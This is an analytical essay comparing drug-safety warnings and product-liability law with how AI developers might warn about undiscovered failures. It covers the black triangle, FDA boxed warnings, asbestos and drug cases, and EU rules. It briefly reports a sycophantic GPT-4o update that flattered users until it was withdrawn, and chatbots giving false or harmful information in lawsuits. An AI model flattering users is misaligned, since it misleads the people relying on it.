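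A caveat may help doctors judge a drug's data without changing their opinion of the drug. According to Pink Sheet's *Pitching Drugs To Physicians*, an FDA study found that doctors judged data on cancer drugs more appropriately when sales material disclosed the data's limits, but their overall view of the drugs' benefits stayed the same.

### The black triangle

The UK has instead marked new medicines with an inverted black triangle. When the MHRA described the scheme in 2009, the symbol appeared next to a drug's name in advertisements and in the reference books that doctors use. The agency usually reviewed a drug's status after two years but kept the triangle until it considered the drug's safety well established. It could also restore the triangle to an older medicine, because a drug can cause new side effects in a new group of patients. Caspofungin, for example, regained the triangle after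 regulators approved it for children.

Since 2013, medicines under additional monitoring in the European Union have carried a similar triangle. The leaflet in the box says that monitoring "will allow quick identification of new safety information" and asks patients to report any side effects. Unlike the sentence in the heartburn trial, this statement leaves patients to infer from the request for reports that a new drug may have serious side effects nobody knows about.

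*Impact of the black triangle label on prescribing of new drugs* (Horton, Gerhard and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the triangle made British family doctors more cautious. The study used medical records to follow 33,441 people who started taking escitalopram, an antidepressant, or tadalafil or vardenafil, which treat erectile dysfunction. If the triangle had been holding doctors back, prescriptions should have risen when the MHRA removed it, but they did not. New prescriptions were most common soon after approval, when the drugs were least familiar, and declined afterwards. Patent expiry affected prescribing more than removing the triangle did.

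People who started the drugs while the triangle was there were slightly less likely to have several illnesses or a recent stay in hospital than those who started later. Horton and colleagues found similar trends over the same years in comparable drugs without a triangle, so doctors' caution about the triangle may not explain the difference.

The study covered only three drugs, and doctors might take more notice of the triangle on a drug with more worrying known risks. Careful doctors might also have gradually become less cautious as a drug grew familiar, well before the triangle was removed, so its removal would not have changed their prescribing. Still, these records provide no evidence that the triangle made prescribing more cautious.

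### What people think the triangle means

Many people do not know what the triangle is for. *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors* (Januskiene, Segec and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of an online survey the EMA ran in 2017. About half of the 2,918 participants were health professionals. Overall, 51 per cent of participants had seen the triangle and its accompanying statement. The figure was 83 per cent among pharmacists and 30 per cent among patients.

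When survey respondents were asked what the symbol meant, 36 per cent gave an answer the researchers classed as correct and 20 per cent misunderstood it. The rest gave no answer, did not know or wrote too little to judge. Some thought the triangle meant that a drug was toxic or had more side effects than others. Others took it for advice to drive carefully or a washing instruction. Understanding among the general public is probably lower, because people who answer a survey about side effects are likely to know more about medicines than most. Familiarity did not seem to help much, as only 37 per cent of UK respondents understood the triangle even though the UK had used one long before the rest of the EU.

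The researchers counted an answer as correct if it mentioned reporting side effects or the newness of the drug, so even the 36 per cent doesn't measure how many people understood that a drug might have undiscovered side effects. Someone could know that the triangle is a request for reports without ever thinking about what those reports might reveal. The researchers also counted "unknown safety profile" as a misunderstanding. That answer exaggerates, since these drugs have been through trials or have other safety evidence, but it is closer to a warning about unknown harm than an answer that mentions only reporting.

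The symbol also covers many drugs that are not new. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) found that 2,099 medicines were on the monitoring list in December 2016. Of these, 9 per cent were listed because they contained a new active substance, and 88 per cent because regulators had required a further safety study. Many in the second group had been on the market for years, and most belonged to a few large groups of medicines with the same ingredient. If each group counts as one entry, new substances make up 63 per cent of the list. Patients see the same triangle whichever reason applies.

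One medicine could also carry a triangle while another with the same ingredient did not. Some national regulators reported that patients saw the unmarked version as safer. Another noted signs that some patients were avoiding marked medicines. In the heartburn trial, avoiding the new drug counted as the better choice because the older one worked just as well. But a patient who needs a marked medicine and has no good substitute could be harmed by avoiding it.

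### Whether the triangle brings in reports

The triangle's main purpose is to get people to report side effects, so that regulators discover unknown ones sooner. This is a sensible response to undiscovered harm, because earlier reports could protect later patients even if the warning changed nobody's choice of drug. Reporting could improve a lot, since Januskiene and colleagues cite a review in which as many as 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

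There is little evidence that the triangle achieves this. The EMA compared reports for 11 medicines in the year before and the year after they were added to the monitoring list. Five contained a new active substance. Reports began to increase significantly faster for two of those, and the other three showed no significant change. Of the six medicines on the list because of a required safety study, three showed no change in the trend and three showed a significant fall. The Commission found the evidence inconclusive and recommended collecting more. Because the comparison covered so few medicines and could not remove other influences on reporting, it could have missed a real effect.

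People's own accounts are a little more encouraging. In the EMA's survey, 37 per cent of the 227 people who had reported a side effect from a drug with a triangle said the symbol had influenced their decision. Respondents were also most willing to report reactions that were serious, new or linked to a new medicine, which are the reports most likely to reveal an undiscovered side effect. But 88 per cent said they would probably or definitely report a reaction to a medicine with a triangle, and the same share said so of any new medicine, so the symbol may add little for people who already know that a drug is new.

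Patients may also leave a side effect unreported because a doctor did not take it seriously. Of the 74 patients and members of the public who gave their own reason for not reporting a side effect, 44 said a doctor had not believed them or had refused to report it.

The European Union is revising its medicines law, and the Parliament and member states reached political agreement on 11 December 2025, according to the EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The effect on the triangle is unclear. DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a long overview by the Commission's health department, lists a new symbol for antimicrobial drugs but does not mention the triangle. The new rules will also introduce electronic leaflets, which could make it easier to replace a general warning with a specific one once someone finds a side effect. The Commission planned formal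 adoption for the last quarter of 2026, and most of the rules are due to apply from late 2028.

The United States has no equivalent symbol. In 2007 a committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended one for new drugs, along with limits on advertising the drugs to the public while they carried it. By 2015 neither Congress nor the FDA had acted on these recommendations.

### Why the sentence worked better than the symbol

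The studies differ in much more than wording, so they do not establish that plain sentences work and symbols do not. The heartburn participants were members of the public making one imaginary choice, with the warning and the alternative on the same screen. Horton and colleagues studied doctors making thousands of real decisions, often about drugs they had prescribed before. Doctors also have to consider the patient's other illnesses, the cost and what has worked so far, any of which could outweigh a small symbol.

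The doctors may also have had less to learn. A doctor usually knows that a drug is new and that new drugs can have unexpected side effects, whereas a quarter of the public thought that approved drugs had no serious side effects. Horton and colleagues' records don't show whether the triangle failed to change prescribing because doctors ignored it or because they had already taken the drug's newness into account.

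To find out whether wording matters, researchers would need to test the heartburn sentence in real prescribing. For example, they could show it to randomly chosen doctors on the screen where they select a drug, and show other doctors only the triangle. Schwartz and Woloshin noted in 2015 that nobody had tested how the triangle affects patients' sense of uncertainty about a new drug. Until researchers run both tests, the fairest reading is that a plain sentence about undiscovered harm can change an easy choice but has not been shown to change a hard one.

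### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The heartburn warning worked because people could choose an older drug that was just as good. AI users rarely have that option. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a user who chose Sol to avoid undiscovered failures would have accepted more known failures. No current chatbot has a record close to eight years long. A similar warning about AI would be more useful to a business that has tested one version of a model and can keep using it while others try the new one.

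A drug also stays the same while doctors learn about it. It took eight years to work out who was at risk from Tysabri, and the findings were useful because patients were still taking the same substance. A chatbot may change several times in a year. If chatbots carried a black triangle until their safety was well established, most would never lose it, and a symbol on most products would be as uninformative as the disclaimer under the chat box.

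AI developers are better placed in other ways. Drug regulators took a median of 4.2 years to issue the first serious warning, while users exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o update in two days. Hundreds of millions of people use the same chatbot, and its developer can see their conversations, whereas a drug regulator must wait for someone to link an illness to a drug. This advantage is smaller for failures that users don't notice or that affect only a few of them. Drugs for rare diseases have the same problem.

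AI developers have no comparable figures, though. Downing and colleagues could calculate the figures for drugs because the FDA lists every drug it approves and publishes its major safety decisions. Without such a record for AI models, a developer could tell users that new failures will probably emerge, but not how many similar models had developed a serious one within a year, or which kinds of model had developed them most often.

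AI users also start with different beliefs from the participants in the heartburn trial. Many of those participants trusted approved drugs too much, so the explanation corrected a mistake. Most people in Kelley and colleagues' survey already knew that generative AI makes mistakes, so a general warning would correct much less. But someone can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still assume that its developer has found all the serious ones. People who assume this would learn the most from a sentence like the one about the heartburn drug, though nobody seems to have measured how many there are.

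## Do drug warnings change practice once a danger is known?

Regulators cannot warn doctors about a specific side effect until somebody finds it. They can then tell doctors what the danger is, which patients face it and how to avoid it. If doctors reliably followed this advice, the side effect would mainly harm people who took the drug before the danger was known. But doctors have acted on some warnings and largely ignored others.

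*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings. Dusetzina and her colleagues published the full review the following year. The studies covered 16 drugs or drug classes, and a third of the studies concerned antidepressants. About half examined boxed warnings, about half examined public advisories, and 14 examined letters to doctors, with some covering more than one kind. Most used insurance or pharmacy claims, which record what patients received but not what their doctors told them.

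The table sorts the results by what the FDA wanted doctors to do. It also draws on *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

| Advice to doctors | Typical response |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely, for example with blood tests | Small or temporary increases in monitoring, with little further gain from repeating the advice |
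| Do not prescribe two particular drugs together | Significant declines in most cases, but often only after a year or more, or after repeated warnings |
| Do not use the drug in a particular group of patients | Often large declines in that group, and smaller ones among patients who were not at risk |
| Use the drug with caution | Anything from no change to a large decline |

When the FDA recommended monitoring, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug but barely increased monitoring. That may be because a doctor can stop prescribing a drug with one decision, whereas monitoring requires many.

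Doctors changed their prescribing more for new patients than for people already taking a drug, and they abandoned a drug faster if an alternative existed. Specific and repeated messages worked better overall. But Dusetzina reports that patients and doctors were largely unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations.

The review could not separate the effect of a warning from that of earlier news or changes in drug marketing. Weak study designs may also exaggerate the effects. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that many studies only compare use before and after a warning, although use may already have been falling. Studies that account for earlier trends tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

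### Cisapride

Cisapride was a drug for severe night-time heartburn. It could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, including some common antibiotics. In June 1998 the FDA added to the drug's boxed warning that it was contraindicated for these patients, meaning doctors should not prescribe it to them. The manufacturer, Janssen, also wrote to doctors.

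Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared use of the drug in the year before this warning and the year after, using records from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Before the warning, 26, 30 and 60 per cent of cisapride users in the three groups should not have been taking it. Afterwards, the figures were 24, 28 and 58 per cent. There was little improvement even among people who started the drug after the warning, so doctors' reluctance to change a treatment that seemed to be working can't fully explain the result.

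The warning seems much more effective in *Contraindicated medications dispensed with cisapride* (Weatherby, 2001), which counted how often members of a New England health plan collected cisapride and a contraindicated medicine on the same day. The number was already falling steadily, and an earlier letter to doctors, in October 1995, made no discernible difference to that trend. After the June 1998 letter, same-day dispensing fell by 66 per cent.

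These results can both be right, because the second study looked at a much narrower problem. If 3 in every 100 cisapride users had been collecting a contraindicated medicine on the same day as their cisapride, a fall of two-thirds would reduce contraindicated use by 2 in 100, which is what Smalley and colleagues found. Their figures also included people whose illnesses made cisapride dangerous, and pharmacists often don't know about those illnesses.

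The 1998 letter also went to more people than the earlier one, and press coverage and warnings to large organisations that supply dispensing information to pharmacies reinforced it. Pharmacists were well placed to catch dangerous combinations when two doctors did not know what the other had prescribed. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, when patients received cisapride with a forbidden drug, the same doctor had prescribed both in half of cases, but the same pharmacy had supplied both in 89 per cent.

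Other studies of cisapride are less clear. *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000), which had a co-author from Janssen, found that overlapping prescriptions fell by 15 per cent after the 1995 letter and by 30 per cent after the 1998 one. *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands*, by De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues, found that warnings had a limited effect in absolute terms, even though doctors could have prescribed alternatives. Having an alternative evidently isn't enough if the doctor doesn't notice the danger when prescribing.

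By the end of 1999, there had been 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms in people taking cisapride, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). Janssen ended general sales of the drug in the United States in July 2000, but kept a restricted programme for patients who had no effective alternative and met strict criteria.

### Troglitazone

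Troglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Rezulin, reached the US market in March 1997, and reports of severe liver damage began that year. The FDA responded with stricter labelling and told doctors to test patients' livers regularly, then tightened this advice several times. *FDA makes labeling changes for Rezulin* describes a later version of the advice, which followed at least 28 deaths from liver failure. Doctors were to test each patient before treatment, monthly for the first year and every three months after that.

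David Graham and colleagues at the FDA used records from a large managed care organisation to examine whether patients received these tests. They reported in 2001 that the share of patients tested before treatment rose from 15 to about 45 per cent over the course of four FDA interventions, so the warnings had some effect. But even after the last intervention, fewer than 5 per cent of patients had received every recommended test by their third month on the drug.

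A long series of tests is hard to complete even if doctors and patients are fairly conscientious. The schedule required about 13 tests in the first year. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being done, only about 5.5 per cent of patients would have them all. A patient who misses one test still gets some protection from the others, but liver damage could develop unnoticed before the next one.

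The FDA removed troglitazone from the market in March 2000, after 90 confirmed cases of liver failure and 63 deaths. Relias Media's *FDA Removes Rezulin From the U.S. Market* notes that the agency acted only once it had approved two safer drugs of the same type, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. The lack of a close substitute had been a reason to keep troglitazone available, but while it remained on the market, patients depended on tests that most did not fully receive.

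### Substitutes, instructions and enforcement

Rosiglitazone itself was later suspected of causing heart problems. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that dispensing fell substantially between May and October 2007. Canada's official warning came in November, so it cannot explain that fall, although use continued to decline afterwards. Use fell most among people who took rosiglitazone alone and least among those who took it with at least two other diabetes drugs. The researchers suggest that doctors may have struggled to find a replacement drug for the second group, whose diabetes was probably more advanced.

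A clear instruction also seems to help. In Scotland, regulators warned twice, in 2004 and 2009, about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence that prescribing fell because of the 2004 warning than because of the 2009 one. The two warnings differed markedly in design and distribution. The researchers connect their result to earlier findings that warnings work better when they specify what prescribers should do, but with only two warnings, the study can't show how much of the difference in effect was due to the instruction.

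Insurers can reinforce a warning by refusing to pay for a drug or by requiring approval before a pharmacy supplies it, but they often do neither. Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes*, examined ten new boxed warnings about deaths or heart problems, covering nine drugs that all had safer alternatives. Two years later, Medicare drug plans had on average become stricter about the drug in only five of the ten cases.

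One of these warnings concerned propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug that can cause fatal liver failure. The FDA warned of the danger and restricted the drug to patients who could not tolerate an alternative called methimazole. Every plan had covered propylthiouracil without conditions before the warning, and coverage did not change significantly in the next two years. Dhruva and colleagues did not measure prescriptions, so doctors may have followed the advice anyway. But the plans' coverage rules would not have stopped a doctor who had missed the warning from prescribing the drug.

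### Labels that list too much

A warning about a newly discovered danger usually joins a long list of older ones. Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* describes a count of the side effects on US drug labels that Jon Duke and colleagues published in 2011. They downloaded every label on a federal website on 17 December 2009 and used software to extract the side effects. The average label listed about 70, and the longest listed 525. At that average, the labels for a patient taking five medicines would list about 350 side effects, some of them repeated.

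In 2006 the FDA issued guidelines to discourage "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event, no matter how infrequent or minor", Psychiatric News reports. Labels still became more complex. Newer drugs go through more rigorous trials, and widely used drugs attract more reports, according to a Better Health account of the research. A long list may therefore mean that many people have studied or taken a drug, not that it is especially dangerous.

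Duke and colleagues warned that so much information could make doctors less likely to understand the important warnings. They counted side effects but did not test what doctors understood, so this is a plausible inference. Duke wanted the FDA to require manufacturers to keep reassessing the evidence for listed effects that had no clear causal link to the drug. He also wanted research into labels tailored to individual patients, which could leave out irrelevant dangers.

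### The antidepressant warnings

The dispute over antidepressants for young people is about whether a warning may do more serious harm by keeping patients from treatment they need. The FDA issued an advisory in 2003, required a boxed warning for children and adolescents from 2005, and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to watch these patients for suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

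The warning is based on randomised trials. In the trials with children, suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about twice as common on antidepressants as on a placebo. A later analysis covered 372 trials with 99,231 adults. Among those under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo. There was no overall difference in risk among people aged 25 to 64, and older people on the drugs had a lower risk.

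*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviews 11 studies, selected from 34 because their designs were strong enough to limit bias. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely for suicidal thoughts after the warnings, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less mental health care. Doctor's visits about depression fell by 20 to 40 per cent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 per cent, according to The Hospitalist. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers treat as a proxy for suicide attempts, then increased markedly, as did suicide deaths.

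Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the FDA should reconsider the warnings. The strongest reply is *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Regulation, 2026), by Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, who wrote the analyses of the trials. It responds to an article by Khan and others that blamed the warning for youth suicides, but most of its objections also apply to the 2024 review.

The first objection is that the timing does not fit. Between early 2005 and the end of 2007, antidepressant prescribing to young people fell by 20 per cent. Over the same period, the suicide rate fell by 30 per cent among girls aged 15 to 19 and by 13 per cent among boys of that age. If less treatment caused more suicides, the suicide rate should have risen. Prescribing had returned to its 2004 level by 2011. The sharp rise in suicides among girls began in 2013 or 2014, when more young people were taking antidepressants than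 before the warning.

Stone and colleagues also doubt that the warning caused the fall in prescribing. Prescriptions fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, although the warning then covered only people under 18. News stories and lawsuits had begun earlier, and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35 per cent between 2004 and 2006 as popular brands lost their patents. But Dusetzina's review found that warnings about one group of patients often affect others, so a fall among adults does not rule out that the warning had an effect.

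In their reply, Regulation's *Barriers to Care Remain* (2026), Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a causal link between the warning and suicide rates is hard to establish. They attribute the delay partly to old labels, which stay in circulation after a change. Old labels might account for a delay of months or a few years, but they don't explain why suicides among girls rose most sharply after prescribing had recovered.

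Both sides also appeal to Europe, where regulators put a similar warning in the ordinary precautions section of the label. European labels advise against treating depression in under-18s with these drugs, which is stricter than the American advice, yet suicide rates among older teenagers there have generally been stable or falling. Stone and colleagues conclude that strict warnings do not cause suicides, while Khan and colleagues conclude that regulators can warn doctors without a boxed warning. Too much else differs between Europe and the United States for the comparison to settle the dispute.

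Khan and colleagues propose taking the warning out of the box and seeing whether outcomes improve. This would be another before-and-after comparison, open to the same objections as the first. Better evidence is hard to get because nobody can issue a national warning to a random sample of the population, as Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues point out in *Response to "Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides"*. They argue that researchers must therefore rely on the strongest non-randomised designs. *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants* (Plöderl and Hengartner, 2021) analysed suicide rates and did not detect the change in trend that the warning's opponents describe.

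The evidence that young people received less treatment after the warnings is much stronger than the evidence that the warnings caused more suicides. Little evidence suggests that the warnings achieved their purpose, though this rests on a single study of monitoring. As with troglitazone, the FDA asked doctors to stay vigilant, and their more visible response was to use the drug less.

Researchers are still debating the underlying danger. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that antidepressants appear to protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among younger people. That is compatible with the trials, which found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Meanwhile, the British regulator, the MHRA, has decided to warn patients more directly, and in October 2026 it announced new and updated patient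 information for antidepressants. *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies may hand out a card about suicidal behaviour before it becomes more widely available in medicine packs.

### When the warning is wrong

An effective warning does harm if the danger turns out to be smaller than regulators feared. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning about serious psychiatric effects, including suicide, on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Dhruva and colleagues found that the share of Medicare plans covering it without conditions fell from 60 to 51 per cent within a year. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that varenicline use in Medicaid fell by 38 per cent, and that the decline may have damaged public health. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase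 in these effects. Some people who avoided varenicline in the meantime probably kept smoking.

In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove another warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, this time from GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss, according to its *Drug Safety Communications*. Regulators often have to warn before they can be sure, and a mistaken warning does more damage if it changes behaviour quickly.

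AI developers can often avoid having to persuade people, because they can change the product itself. A drug company cannot alter tablets that patients already have at home or make a doctor order 13 blood tests. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in about 24 hours, users benefited without reading a warning or changing their habits. But a developer that has found a failure and cannot yet fix it depends on users' behaviour, much as a drug company does. The experience with troglitazone suggests that simply telling those users to stay vigilant would protect few of them.

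## What does the law ask of a maker who could not have known?

When a product injures someone because of a danger nobody had discovered, a court may have to decide whether the maker should pay for failing to warn about it. American judges have argued over this for decades, mostly in cases about asbestos and drugs. Their answers affect what AI developers have reason to test and publish.

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and it is not reasonably safe without them. The duty to warn therefore covers only foreseeable risks. But the Institute's comments treat a maker as knowing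 whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a company can't avoid the duty by not testing.

A developer that discounted a failure knew something about it, and one that left an obvious risk untested probably should have known about it. The hard cases are failures that nobody had imagined.

### Paying for a danger nobody knew about

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) is the best-known decision against makers who plead ignorance. Workers and their families had sued asbestos companies over exposure dating back to the 1930s. The companies replied that until the 1960s American doctors thought asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed much more of the dust. The facts were in dispute, but all six judges agreed that even if the companies were right, this would not excuse them.

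In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company behaved reasonably. Under strict liability, it asks whether the product was reasonably safe, and asbestos without a warning was unsafe whether or not anyone knew it. The judges accepted that no company can warn of a danger it could not have known about, but they were deciding who should pay for the injuries.

The court thought the loss should fall on the companies, which could insure themselves and pass the cost on in their prices. The companies objected that nobody can price an unknown hazard, so insurers would charge all manufacturers more. The court saw some truth in this, but preferred spreading the cost to leaving the whole loss with the people who fell ill.

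The court also expected liability to encourage research. What scientists know about a product depends partly on how much its makers spend on research, so a company that must pay for harm from undiscovered hazards has a reason to look for them. And the judges doubted that a jury could determine what scientists could have known in a given year, since experts would have to speculate about tests that nobody had run.

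### "Warns one of nothing"

Two years after deciding *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court confined that ruling to its own facts. *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned a woman with grey teeth whose father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin when she was a small child. The court held that drug makers must warn only of dangers they know about or should know about. It explained: "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing."

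The judges still made it difficult for a company to use ignorance as a defense. The company has to prove that the information was not reasonably available, and the court holds it to the standard of an expert in its field. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers can count as knowledge, even before studies establish the cause. A company that learns of a danger after selling a product may also have to tell existing customers.

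Lederle could not claim ignorance for the whole period. In November 1962 it proposed warning that all its tetracyclines, the family of antibiotics that includes Declomycin, could discolor teeth. The FDA found too little evidence about Declomycin in particular, and Lederle added the warning only in December 1963, after eight doctors had complained. The court ordered a new trial.

Taken literally, the court's remark about unknowable dangers conflicts with the heartburn experiment, in which one sentence about side effects that might yet emerge led more people to choose the older drug. A similar sentence might have led Feldman's father to choose an older antibiotic. But it could not have told him what to avoid, and an older tetracycline might not have helped, since other tetracyclines also stained teeth.

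The California Supreme Court took a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the case of an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" the majority asked. They reasoned that makers would become insurers against every injury if a missing warning made a product defective even when nobody could have written it. They also cited an earlier drug case in which the court had feared that such liability would discourage companies from developing new products. The court has since applied the same test to prescription drugs, asking whether a danger was known or reasonably knowable.

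This rule is still stricter than negligence. A company whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings might reasonably decide not to warn, but under *Anderson* it can be liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not ignore a failure that outside researchers had demonstrated just because its own tests looked good.

In a separate opinion, Justice Mosk objected that the majority's knowledge requirement left little difference between strict liability and negligence. Justice Broussard, in another, agreed with the majority about warnings but pointed out that an injured person can also argue that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. That argument may not depend on what the maker could have known, so somebody hurt by a failure nobody had imagined might have a claim about the design even with no claim about the warning.

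### Unimagined is not the same as unknowable

The majority in *Anderson* had the better argument about warnings, because a warning that nobody could have written could not have protected anyone. *Beshada* is more persuasive about compensation, but its argument for compensation barely depends on the missing warning. If makers should pay because they can spread the cost, they should pay whether or not a warning would have helped.

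What the law requires of AI developers depends largely on how courts define "knowable." In *Beshada* the court treated a danger as knowable if a scientist could have found it with the tests available at the time. By that definition, even the strangest recent AI failures were probably knowable. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have found the tokens it couldn't repeat, and simple questions exposed the reversal curse.

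Nobody can ask a chatbot every possible question. If a failure counted as knowable whenever some test would have exposed it, almost every chatbot failure would be knowable and the defence would almost never apply. The standard in *Feldman* is more forgiving because it covers only information that a company could reasonably have obtained. A court applying it might excuse a developer for missing the unrepeatable tokens in 2022. It would have much less reason to do so after researchers had published the failure and a simple way to find it.

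### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, list AI systems as an example of software, including those that people use over the internet.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer could not escape liability just because its own staff had never thought of the problem.

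| Rule | Is it a defence that the danger was unknowable? | Who has to prove what was knowable? |
|---|---|---|
| *Beshada* (1982) | No | Nobody, because it is irrelevant |
| *Feldman* (1984) | Yes | The maker |
| *Anderson* (1991) | Yes | The injured person |
| EU directive (2024) | Yes, unless a member state has ruled it out | The maker |

The European defence depends on what people could discover at the product's launch and for as long as the maker controlled it. A maker keeps control while it can supply updates, which for a chatbot on the developer's own servers presumably means the whole life of the product. Suppose a developer launches a model in January, researchers publish a failure in March, and the failure injures someone in June. The developer probably could not defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about the failure in January, although courts have yet to interpret the wording.

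A maker can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Even then, it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. An update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so a chatbot launched before December 2026 could later come under the new rules.

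One recital is in tension with the defence, because it says that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". Most undiscovered AI failures would fit that description. An injured user could argue that developers know their models behave unpredictably, so only the particular form of the failure was unknown. A developer could reply that the defence is in the articles, which recitals can help to interpret but cannot override.

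Member states can also keep existing national rules that deny the defence, or deny it for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies this. The same failure could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the woman who underprices her lamp because of a wrong fee could not claim under it. It also doesn't count information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or just wrong information. Under the old rules, the EU's highest court held in 2021 that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. The directive also exempts non-commercial open-source software, which probably excludes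 many of the models on Hugging Face.

### What the AI Act requires in instructions

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to give instructions to the organisations using them. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, the accuracy to expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Like the American duty to warn, this requirement does not cover dangers that nobody could foresee.

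Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Neither document is intended for ordinary chatbot users. Article 50, which Blanchard and colleagues cite as an example of the EU's approach to transparency, requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but not to tell them where it is likely to fail.

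### Does a blanket disclaimer protect a developer?

For injuries covered by the new European directive, a disclaimer offers little protection. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". It can't exclude liability by contract either, so a use-at-your-own-risk clause would not defeat an injured person's claim.

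A warning could still make a small difference. Courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions when they decide how much safety people could expect. They may also reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, and a developer might argue that a user was at fault for ignoring a clear warning. That argument would be stronger for a warning about the specific danger than for a line that appears under every answer.

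*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, is a common example of a company being held responsible for its chatbot. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues report that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

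This reasoning is awkward for any company that expects customers to check its chatbot against its other pages. But the outcome did not depend on a disclaimer, the sum was small, and the decision does not bind other courts. In addition, the defendant was the airline that used the chatbot, not the developer of a model.

A disclaimer helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors made it less reasonable to read the answer as fact. The journalist had seen the warnings and did not believe the claim, so the case leaves open what happens when a user believes an answer and is harmed as a result. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes such a lawsuit, by a man who says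 bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

### The suits against OpenAI

Failure to warn is now a common accusation against AI companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for failure to warn, among other claims. In its defence, OpenAI cited its terms of use, under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk and agree not to treat it as their only source of truth. By June 2026 the company faced dozens of individual suits, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more in October.

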